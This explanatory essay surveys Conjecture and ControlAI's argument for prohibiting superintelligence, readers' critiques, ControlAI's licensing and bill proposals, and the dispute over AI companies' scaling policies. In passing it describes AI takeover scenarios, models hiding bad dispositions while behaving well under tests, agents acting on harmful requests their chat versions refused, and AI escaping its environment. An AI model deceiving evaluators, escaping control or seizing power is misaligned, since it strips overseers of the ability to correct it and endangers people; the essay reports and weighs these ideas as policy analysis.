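# Conjecture and ControlAI's case for prohibiting superintelligence

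## Who the authors are and why they think trial and error will fail

Superintelligence, or ASI, is hypothetical AI that would be more capable than any human, or than all humans together, across a wide range of tasks. Some people who expect companies to succeed in building it want governments to ban its development first, along with that of certain precursors, while permitting other AI development. Two linked organisations, the London company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, have argued for this in detail. In October 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. At the end of that month Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues (2024) published *The Compendium*, which explains to non-technical readers why they think the race to build superintelligence could end in human extinction.

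Engineers usually make a technology safe by trial and error. They build something, find out how it fails, fix it, and then build a more powerful version. When applied to AI, this approach is called iterative safety. Leahy and his co-authors think it will stop working at about the time AI can do AI research, because the fixes would then come too late.

### Conjecture and ControlAI

Leahy used to build the kind of system he now wants to restrict. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to reproduce OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and give the result away. Its GPT-J was the largest open-source model of that type when it came out in June 2021. The next year Leahy, Alfour and Sid Black founded Conjecture, a venture-backed business, to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. The forum wiki entry *Conjecture* (2022) lists among its investors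 the brothers Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023 and runs it as a non-profit in Britain and the United States. ControlAI's *About Us* says its staff draft bills, seek out politicians and journalists, and make videos. Donations were ControlAI's main source of money in 2025, according to the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament.

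The two organisations have long shared people. Leahy was campaigning with ControlAI by autumn 2023 and served as an adviser to it. Miotti and Leahy wrote *The Compendium* with Alfour, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi, and Shimi has since worked at ControlAI as a policy researcher. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director, a post he still holds.

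Connor Leahy discussed the document with Gus Docker in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. He said that the idea was his and that he then brought in the others, who probably did more of the work. He wanted the whole argument in one place and free of jargon. He also described himself as independent, with no funder to offend, though he was running a venture-backed company at the time.

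### The argument in six steps

The authors use the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, in two ways. They introduce it as AI that exceeds human intelligence, but in the argument itself they mean AI that can do any task a human can do on a computer. Leahy gave Docker the same definition. The argument depends on this second meaning because AI research is largely done on computers. Once AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, each generation can speed up the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

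A timeline is how long it will be until AGI or superintelligence exists. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which is fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades. Someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2060 can still expect a fast takeoff.

With those terms in place, the reasoning of Leahy and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Resources limit AI progress, and insight does not. Developers get more capable models by adding chips, data and money, so nobody has to wait for a scientific discovery. The authors argue for this from the record of the past decade.
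2. No theory of intelligence predicts what a model will be able to do. Researchers do have scaling laws, which relate the resources spent on training to the model's average error, or loss. Leahy's objection is that nobody can read off from the loss whether a model can, for instance, drive a car. The authors conclude that people have to go by the observed trend, and the trend is steeply upward.
3. AI that can do all computer work can do AI research. This follows almost directly from the definition of AGI.
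4. AGI then scales quickly to superintelligence. In their summary the authors simply assert this. Leahy supplied a mechanism in the interview: a company could copy one such system onto millions of chips, the copies would work faster than people and never tire, and whatever one copy learned the rest could have at once. He expected the passage to take "six months or less", but gave no calculation for the figure.
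5. Humans lose control to systems that are indifferent to them. The support is an analogy. Humans have driven many other species to extinction without bearing them any malice, and a far more capable AI could reshape the world in the same way.
6. Keeping control is a harder problem than the race leaves time to solve. The authors think it would take breakthroughs worthy of Nobel prizes and billions or trillions of dollars. They write that they "suspect" there is not enough time, which is a fair label for a judgement of this kind.

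The claim that resources limit progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI would scale quickly. A million automated researchers would supply a great deal of insight, but they would still need chips and electricity for their experiments. If insight is not what holds AI back, it is unclear why they would speed up progress so much. Conjecture and ControlAI could answer that automated researchers would find ways to get more out of the same chips, or would earn the money to buy more. That is plausible, but the first answer implies that insight matters.

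Some of the supporting detail was also shaky. Leahy and colleagues named electrical power as the most likely obstacle to further growth and said that the data centres that train AI can use as much of it as 1,000 average American households. A reader of the version posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum, calculated that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, as much as 121,000 households. The authors promised to check their figure, which, if wrong, understated the power consumption they wanted to stress.

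More generally, Docker wondered whether AI agents might stall just short of being reliable, as self-driving cars had. At 18 he had decided not to get a driving licence because self-driving cars seemed so close. Leahy replied by imagining a quantity that doubles every two years and has reached 3 units after a century. Anyone who extrapolates from the average pace will expect to wait about 3,000 years for 100 units, but at the doubling rate it takes about ten. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the steady doubling that Docker was questioning. It also addresses only how soon AGI might arrive, and the case against trial and error depends far more on how quickly AGI would turn into superintelligence.

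### How a fast takeoff removes the second try

Trial and error works only if a fault appears in a system that people can still switch off or repair, and they have enough time to repair it before a stronger system arrives. A takeoff of a few months threatens both conditions. Developers might find a fault in an early AGI and still be working on it when its successors had surpassed human ability. The authors write that an AI about as capable as humanity could pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months.

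Developers would have less need of a second try if they could calculate in advance what a system would do. Leahy thinks they are nowhere near this, because they grow a neural network from data rather than write it line by line, and nobody knows in detail how the resulting program works. He contrasted this with the Oracle database, an old commercial product which, by one former employee's account, has some 20 million lines of code that no one fully understands. A small change to it breaks thousands of tests and can take months to go through. Leahy considers this a miserable way to make software, but thinks the mess at least slows the product's growth. Neural networks are not slowed in this way, since developers can add chips and data and get a more powerful system without understanding it any better than the last.

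Docker pointed out that OpenAI had been selling a chatbot for years without disaster, despite the model's faults. Leahy disputed this, citing scams, deepfakes and social media full of machine-written text, but his main answer was that the chatbots of the time could not replace a senior engineer or manager outright. A system that could would soon be running in enormous numbers, and every copy would have its faults. The good record of existing products is therefore weak evidence about AGI if the authors are right about how fast things would move once it exists. The record counts for more if they are wrong, because there would be many intermediate systems to learn from.

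Leahy does not reject iteration in principle. He told Docker that alignment could proceed step by step if, after each new model, everyone shut down their chips until they understood every neuron, had a formal theory of how the whole model worked and had removed all the bugs. He added that he was not calling this realistic. It is a much higher bar than medicine sets, since doctors prescribe plenty of drugs whose mechanism nobody fully knows. His complaint is that companies take the largest step they believe they can get away with, as often as possible. Several of them have adopted scaling policies, which are their own published rules on the safeguards they must have before training or releasing more capable models. The authors do not think these policies solve the problem.

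Others share the worry about pace without concluding that superintelligence should be banned. The research group Forethought warns in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that rapid change will by default leave no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". It recommends preparing in advance, and it expects that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems. To argue from a fast takeoff to a ban, one must also believe that nobody will learn to align such a system in time.

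### Whether training good behaviour is enough

AI companies already have a way to correct a model's behavior without understanding how it works internally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. If good behavior learned this way carried over to new situations and stronger models, the missing theory would matter much less.

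The authors call training against bad behaviour whack-a-mole because, in their view, it teaches a system not to display the behaviour but leaves its source in place. Leahy made the same complaint in 2023, when he compared the training to a smiling mask that stays on until someone pushes the model too far. Testing does not reassure him either. Evaluators of a neural network can't check its separate functions, as a programmer can with an ordinary program. They can only try inputs and see what comes out, so they learn only about the situations they thought to try. In a fast takeoff, the situations that matter most would be new ones.

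A reader on LessWrong asked what the whack-a-mole claim was based on, since avoidance of bad behaviour does seem to generalise in practice. Another reader cited three new papers, one of them his own. All three found that safety training carried over poorly from chatbots to agents, systems that act through tools such as a web browser. The models refused to explain how to do something harmful but did it when they had the means. A sceptic noted that one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had refused in 85% of cases, and suggested that weaker models might fail to grasp the consequences of their actions. The researcher who cited the papers agreed that some smarter models did better, but still found the gap worrying.

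Good behaviour therefore carried over in part for the models of late 2024, and the authors' blunt version of the claim goes too far. Some smarter models also did better, which counts against the idea that the problem must grow with capability. The authors' greatest fear is that a model can behave well under examination while whatever would make it behave badly is still there. This is harder to test, because a higher refusal rate can neither rule it out nor confirm it. Their position on behaviour training therefore rests mainly on the general point that nobody understands these systems.

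### What readers found missing

When the document was published, the most common complaint was about the step from superintelligence to extinction. One reader called it a good overview but found no detailed argument for why a godlike AI would kill everyone. He did not think the comparison with a smarter species counted as one. He was not an opponent, but he believed that no detailed and convincing argument existed anywhere, and he asked only that the authors say so in their summary. They replied that several people had told them the same thing, very technical readers much more often than non-technical ones, and that they were working to improve the arguments.

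Readers most directly attacked the comparison with other species. One pointed out that as humans have grown more capable, they have also set up nature reserves and begun trying to bring back the mammoth, so the analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. Another asked why an AI whose values differ only slightly from ours should do much more harm as it becomes more powerful, which the argument did not seem to explain. Chatbots already appear to understand human values fairly well. The authors' claim about indifference assumes that this understanding will not govern what a superintelligence does, and that assumption needs a separate argument.

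A third reader questioned whether the powerful always control the weak, since most armies could overthrow their governments but don't, even though nobody can read or edit a general's mind. Others replied that a coup requires many officers to trust one another, while copies of a single AI model would share values and could coordinate far more easily. One participant still doubted that a billion copies would act together. He expected AI systems to gain most of the world's wealth and power, but thought they might well do it lawfully and without a sudden revolt. Humans could still end up with little influence that way, but they would have longer to notice it happening.

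The objection most relevant to trial and error came from a reader who thought oversight and careful scaling had a decent chance of working. The authors had compared humans checking AI research to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. He expected something more like smart scientists reviewing slightly smarter ones, with the smarter team forced to reveal its thinking as it went and put through a wide range of extreme tests. The authors seemed to him to assume a sudden jump soon after AGI, which he considered possible but was very unsure of.

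## What A Narrow Path would forbid, and how far it has got in legislatures

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* takes the risk of extinction as given and sets out how countries could agree to hold off superintelligence, without one of them imposing this on the rest. The plan has three phases. In the first, Safety, countries immediately pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. In the second, Stability, they build international institutions so that rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, can't undo those laws. In the third, Flourishing, scientists work out how to measure intelligence and how to engineer powerful AI that people can control. The first phase is supposed to allow 20 years for the other two.

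A Narrow Path proposes an international monitoring agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also proposes a joint international laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). One LessWrong reader saw GUARD as a Manhattan Project for AI with a ban on competitors, and suggested that it sell shares and subscriptions to win over the industry. That would reintroduce the commercial pressure that GUARD is meant to be free of.

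Another reader checked the factual claims in the plan's introduction and found proper support for about half. ControlAI had supported the claim that AI could rival humanity by citing a March 2023 article whose author gave ChatGPT an IQ test, though the reader thought the claim was probably true.

### Four prohibitions and three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for policymakers, condenses the first phase into rules that a national regulator could enforce. Four of them are outright prohibitions:

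- AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- AI systems must not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that humans did not write directly.
- AI systems must not be able to escape their designated environment or reach outside networks. This holds even where someone has authorised the access, if the regulator judges its extent unsafe.
- Nobody may develop or run an AI system without a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it will not do specified dangerous things.

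The safety-case rule may be the most restrictive of the four. If Leahy is right that researchers understand neural networks poorly, hardly anyone could write a convincing safety case for a powerful one, and the rule would in effect ban powerful networks until researchers understood them better.

The prohibitions would apply to models of any size. ControlAI also proposes three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and would have to show how they would shut down a system that turned out too dangerous. Data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Products built on a licensed model would need an application licence, granted automatically if the product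 adds no significant capability.

A safety board could change these thresholds and order a shutdown. This partly addresses one reader's worry about *A Narrow Path*, that a company would hesitate to use a kill switch if doing so cost it money.

### How long a cheat would need

The two numerical limits work together. Someone who wants to train a large model in secret can stay below the data-centre limit, but then has to wait. Breakout time is how long a party that breaks the rules would need to train a forbidden model with the hardware it has. For a data centre just under the licensing line, the sum is

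10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP per second = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years.

An Nvidia H100 chip performs at best roughly 10^15 such operations per second, so the threshold corresponds to about 100 chips. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would finish the job in little more than a day. Real training runs take longer because they don't keep chips at their peak, but a regulator would still have years to notice the smaller operation and very little time to notice the larger one unless it was already watching.

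A critic on LessWrong argued that the main weakness of this design is that regulating large data centres does little to stop people from finding better algorithms. If a new training method achieved with 10^24 FLOP what used to take 10^25, the unlicensed data centre would need only 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. It could do this without its owner buying more chips, and the model would stay below the training threshold. Ten unlicensed data centres could get a similar speed-up without a new method if they could split the work efficiently.

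A regulator could respond by lowering the limits, but not for long. After one tenfold gain, restoring the original 3.2 years means licensing anyone with more than about ten H100s, and after a second it means licensing single chips.

ControlAI's proposals include safeguards besides compute limits. The four prohibitions apply below the thresholds, and the licensing brief also refers to benchmarks of general intelligence. *A Narrow Path* backs up the compute limits with a test that compares an AI system with human remote workers. Such a test could catch a capable model that took little computing to train, but only if the regulator knew the model existed. Closing the biggest training programmes would probably also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need computing power to try them out. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the plan, but it makes the 20-year figure hard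 to believe if the plan relies on compute limits alone.

A draft international agreement from November 2025, written by other advocates of halting superintelligence, does more to address the problem. It limits training to 10^24 FLOP, partly because algorithms will improve before any treaty comes into force and partly because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model requires. The lower limit offsets one tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. It does not lengthen breakout time by itself, since a data centre at ControlAI's threshold would reach 10^24 FLOP in the same 116 days. The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, whoever does it. ControlAI's rule covers research done by AI but not by humans, which makes it less burdensome but leaves open the gap the critic pointed to.

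### Too strict, too weak, or too intrusive

Two readers criticised the ban on AI improving AI. One thought it would be too unpopular to pass or, if mild enough to pass, too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that it had narrowed the rule using the concept of a "found system", meaning software produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. It said the rule would leave ordinary programs alone and apply to a very small share of AI activity. The other reader pointed out that developers train nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, by optimisation. That seems right. The definition exempts conventional software, which was not what worried the critics.

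ControlAI later put a different test in its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for Britain. The bill makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research in which the systems act with "material autonomy". A system does so if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage. An engineer could still tell a model to debug a training program, but a company whose models devised and ran their own experiments overnight would be breaking the law unless somebody approved the list of experiments each evening. This test is much more workable than the original rule, though a determined company could get round it by approving each stage without scrutiny.

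Another difficulty is that ControlAI wants each country's regulator to be independent, but a Chinese regulator would not be independent of the ruling party. For China, the plan relies on the foreign inspectors in its second phase, who matter most where a national regulator answers to the government it is supposed to restrain. But the inspectors would need China's consent, which British or American law cannot secure.

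Some critics also fear that enforcement would need an authoritarian state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the chip rules in a rival proposal called Plan A, distinguishes what a regulation directly restricts from the state power that enforcing it can add, as when drug bans led to no-knock raids. The essay estimates that Plan A's rules would directly raise the price of AI chips by perhaps a few per cent, while computing gets about 30% cheaper every year. ControlAI's compute licence would likewise apply to data centres and not to people at home, at least at first. The worry becomes stronger if better algorithms push the limit down towards single chips.

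ControlAI's British draft places some limits on the state. Officials may use the information they collect from chip providers only to administer the act or to investigate and prosecute offences under it. Before ministers impose precautions on developers, they must explain to Parliament why these go no further than the threat requires, and they must review that explanation at least every six months. But the penalties include prison terms of up to life, and an employee who took part in an offence would have to prove a lack of intent.

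### From briefings to bills

*The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out ControlAI's two steps for getting these rules passed: design policies against superintelligence and its precursors, then explain them to everyone involved in making law and ask each to take a public position. In a British pilot lasting less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties backed the campaign, which ControlAI says was over a third of those it briefed. That rate is impressive for such an unusual cause, but politicians who agree to a briefing are probably more open to the idea than those who refuse, and adding their names to a campaign commits them to far less than voting for a law.

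By autumn 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel put the number of supporters at over 125, less than a tenth of the two Houses of Parliament. The statement they had signed recognised superintelligence as a security threat and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but did not endorse a ban.

The government has not moved nearly as far. In a House of Lords debate in January, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister said that Britain's resilience and strategic advantage depended on being competitive in AI. Sobel proposed a "kill switch" amendment that, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. On 8 September 2026 he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

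ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the group drafted that bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, also credits ControlAI with drafting it. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

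The government opposes the bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, found the government open to narrower measures on national security. A month later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that ministers were still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Sobel introduced the bill under a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new law, and the Commons set 13 November for the second reading, the debate on a bill's principles. Such private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law, and this one had not done so by December 2026.

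In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Food & Water Watch's petition supporting it, *Congress*, lists the bill numbers as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493. ControlAI's campaign plan mentions a draft US bill, but that does not show that the group helped write this one. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor their summary mentions ControlAI.

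### What the two bills would do

The two bills share an aim with ControlAI's proposals for a regulator, but they use different means.

| | ControlAI's regulator brief | ControlAI's UK draft | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | AI that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
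| AI improving AI | Prohibited | A crime to pursue automated AI research with "material autonomy" | Ability to modify its own functions treated as a sign of danger |
| Computing power | Licences from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP per second | Designated providers register their customers; ministers settle the details | Pause on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more |
| Permission | Licence and safety case | Precautions that ministers prescribe | Plans before development, approval before deployment |
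| Heaviest penalties | Deletion of the system, prosecution | Life in prison; for companies, the greater of £18 million and 10% of turnover | 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" |

The British definition avoids the difficulty of comparing machine and human intelligence. A court would ask whether a system could defeat the institutions that are supposed to control it, which is closer to what ControlAI fears than a score on an intelligence test. But the definition is hard to apply in time, because the strongest evidence that a system can overpower the police would come only after it had done so.

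The draft therefore relies on provisions about precursors, and these are broad. ControlAI lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A developer who sets out to make a model materially better at any of them is treated as facilitating superintelligence. If the improvement is accidental, the law presumes that the work carried a substantial risk, though a prosecutor would still have to show that the developer handled the risk as no reasonable person would. But a model that improves at programming usually also improves at finding security flaws, and the drafters evidently saw this, since they require precautions against skills that transfer. If read strictly, such a law could stop most progress in general-purpose AI, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to ban only superintelligence and certain precursors.

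The American sponsors changed their definition before introducing the bill. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The first wording would have covered an AI that only equalled people, but the second may not. Leahy and his co-authors' argument implies that this is a serious loss, because they expect human-level AI to do the research that leads to superintelligence.

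Other provisions might close the gap. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction or to modify their own functions. Stan, relying on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls the ability to self-modify a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because chatbots can already deceive people, so a literal ban would cover products now on sale.

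The pause is the part most likely to have an immediate effect. It would start at once for systems at or above 10^25 operations, the same figure as in ControlAI's training licence. The leading companies' models passed that figure some years ago, so the pause would halt their main work. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules, and Congress could make it very long by being slow to fund the department. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

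Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* for the Associated Press, reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. He also wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. That week, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants action on the same risks, called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. The bill had not become law by December 2026, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

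Casar acknowledged that some opponents, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Both bills would commit their governments to seeking an agreement, and the American sponsors would add export controls. Sanders cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can reach one. The treaty is better evidence of political will than of verifiability, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily detect an improved training algorithm, which is small enough to email.

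## The dispute over the companies' scaling policies

Both bills would let a government stop an AI company from training a more powerful model. For now, the companies make that decision themselves, under scaling policies that they write and can change. ControlAI's first campaign, in autumn 2023, opposed these policies. ControlAI and the policies' defenders disagreed partly about whether voluntary rules would hold and partly about honesty, and events over the three years since are relevant to that dispute.

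### How a scaling policy works

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it defined such a policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue.

A scaling policy sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If the company's tests show that a model is near the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, it promises to hold back. Without that promise, the company could do the safety work at whatever pace it liked.

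Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted the first scaling policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly for later. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures.

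Twelve companies had published policies by the end of 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted nine with conditions for halting a model's release and eight with conditions for halting its development. Halting development matters more to Leahy and his co-authors' argument because an unreleased model can still help to build its successor.

### The campaign before Bletchley

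In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The leading companies were promoting scaling policies, and the newly founded ControlAI campaigned to keep the summit from endorsing them. According to ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the policies would let companies make their models more powerful "without limits or guardrails".

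That overstates it, because a threshold is a kind of limit. But a scaling policy does let a company continue until a test gives it reason to stop. ControlAI's later licensing proposals reverse the burden by requiring anyone who wants to continue to make a case for safety first.

The critics also objected that a company sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides what the results mean. One reader who partly sympathised with the critics noted that Amazon had just promised Anthropic $4 billion, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to conclude that it had not yet reached ASL-3. Leahy argues that evaluators learn only about the situations they thought to try. If so, they can discover that a model has a dangerous ability but can't establish that it lacks one.

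ControlAI counts the campaign as a success because the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies and the prime minister avoided the term even when asked about it. ControlAI offers no evidence that the campaign caused either outcome. The setback was also brief, since sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

### What the defenders claimed

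Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, replied in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger 2023) that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it. He proposed writing that condition into scaling policies, because he thought a bare call for a pause gave governments nothing definite to enact. He also expected companies to give up profits from hypothetical future models more readily than profits they were already making. He thought even a permanent stop would most likely come about through scaling policies, with thresholds that are practically impossible to meet.

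Hubinger conceded part of the critics' point about tests. He thought developers could reliably test whether a model was able to do something dangerous if it tried, but that nobody knew how to test whether it would try. He wanted companies to leave an explicit gap in their policies for the second kind of test and fill it once researchers understood the inside of a model well enough. If a company built a model capable of seizing control before researchers reached that point, it would have to stop and work on understanding the model. He hoped governments would have made this rule compulsory by that time.

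Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had helped develop the idea, thought very good scaling policies might cut the risk tenfold, because clear warning signs would probably come before a catastrophe. But in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a 1% risk of extinction "responsible". He wrote that a lasting worldwide pause that also covered chip production would reduce the risk further. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, which might push development into countries with laxer rules and lead to faster catch-up later.

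Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, who is married to Anthropic's president, went further and said the world would pause AI development at once if it were up to him. In *We're not ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies built advanced AI soon and on the current path. He supported scaling policies because people who disagreed about that figure might still agree that certain test results would justify stopping. He feared a botched pause, in which a ban covered large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that progress leapt ahead when the ban ended. This concern is close to the main technical objection to *A Narrow Path*.

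None of the three thought voluntary policies were enough. Christiano wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. Karnofsky wrote that the law should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves, and METR had said from the start that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The disagreement was over whether scaling policies would lead to regulation or give politicians an excuse not to regulate.

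The policy writer Dean Ball has since made a case that relies less on the law. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball (2026) doubts that officials could design safety standards that improve on what the laboratories already do, so he thinks leaving the details to the laboratories is the best available option. But he wants private, expert verifiers to check their compliance. California and New York now require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but nobody verifies that they follow them, which Ball compares to making companies publish accounts without auditors. Within a day of one OpenAI release, a watchdog group alleged on social media that the company had broken the Californian law, and there was no trusted body to settle the matter. Verifiers would help address the complaint that companies judge their own compliance, but the companies would still write the rules.

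### Whether backing a compromise is lying

The angriest part of the dispute began in October 2023, when Leahy and Alfour claimed in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly promoted scaling policies because a stop seemed infeasible. They called this lying, on the ground that hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying whatever your intentions. They said it also did practical damage, because when they argued for a stop, people told them that most of the field disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence".

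One reader answered that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, so long as they don't misrepresent what they prefer. Another asked whether most staff at the laboratories and at Open Philanthropy believed that everyone had a more than 10% chance of dying unless progress stopped. If they didn't, their silence was ordinary disagreement, and the essay would lead people to mistake it for deceit.

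A reader supplied a better example for Leahy and Alfour by recalling the testimony that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave to the US Senate that May. A senator quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. When pressed on his worst fear, he spoke only of "significant harm to the world". Most people would consider this evasive, though it has little to do with scaling policies.

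The charge is wrong about Christiano and Karnofsky. Both set out their views on a pause that same month, and Christiano did so while readers were still arguing about the essay. But Karnofsky said that several people had asked him whether he favoured one. They evidently couldn't tell from his support for scaling policies, and Leahy and Alfour were complaining about this ambiguity.

### Complaints about ControlAI's own conduct

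During the Bletchley campaign, a truck circled Parliament Square playing a clip in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. The back of the truck read "No checks, No limits, No control". An employee of Christiano's organisation saw this as an attack on Christiano, while others thought it fair to quote a relevant expert accurately.

The same employee pointed out that the campaign was anonymous. On 18 October ControlAI's website still did not identify Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director, and *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* did not disclose its authors' connection with the campaign. This was a bad lapse for people who were demanding that everyone else be open about their positions.

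ControlAI also got two things wrong. It claimed on a banner that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance of human extinction at one in four, when he had given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong". It also said companies could opt out of their commitments if a rival might beat them, but Anthropic's policy at the time let the company loosen its commitments only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

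Another complaint was that ControlAI mixed up different issues. Its next campaign, which ran until June 2024, opposed deepfakes, and one critic later called the campaign misleading. He suspected the group cared about deepfakes mainly as a way to slow AI down. Alfour replied that the campaign had given genuine reasons, including fraud and sexual images made without consent, and that the critic had never sent him an argument against it.

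This argument took place in 2026, under Alfour's essay *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*. Alfour claimed that policy organisations had systematically avoided talking about extinction because they believed politicians would not listen. By then, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and won the support of 112. Another critic objected that few if any of them had made AI takeover one of their main issues. He thought it was still unclear whether ControlAI was achieving more than people who worked on better tests or on government AI institutes. Alfour replied that he was rebutting experts who had said the subject was unmentionable, and that it is wrong to work on extinction risk without saying so, regardless of what staying silent might achieve.

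He was right on the narrow point, because politicians did listen. But that isn't enough to show that the quieter approach failed or that the people who chose it were dishonest.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

In 2023 Christiano praised Anthropic's first policy for fixing the test results that would trigger ASL-3 and for requiring the company to define ASL-4 and its tests before scaling past ASL-3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced the fixed tests in October 2024 with a general case that its models were far enough from the thresholds. In March 2025 it dropped the commitment to define each level's tests in advance. That May, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

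Anthropic gave a reason each time, and some of the reasons are good. Fixed tests, for example, do go out of date. But a company that can narrow a requirement just as it takes effect is not tightly bound by it, as the critics had said. A participant in the forum dialogue *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* had called the original policy basically an "IOU on the most important questions". The higher safety levels were still largely undefined when Anthropic abandoned the scheme.

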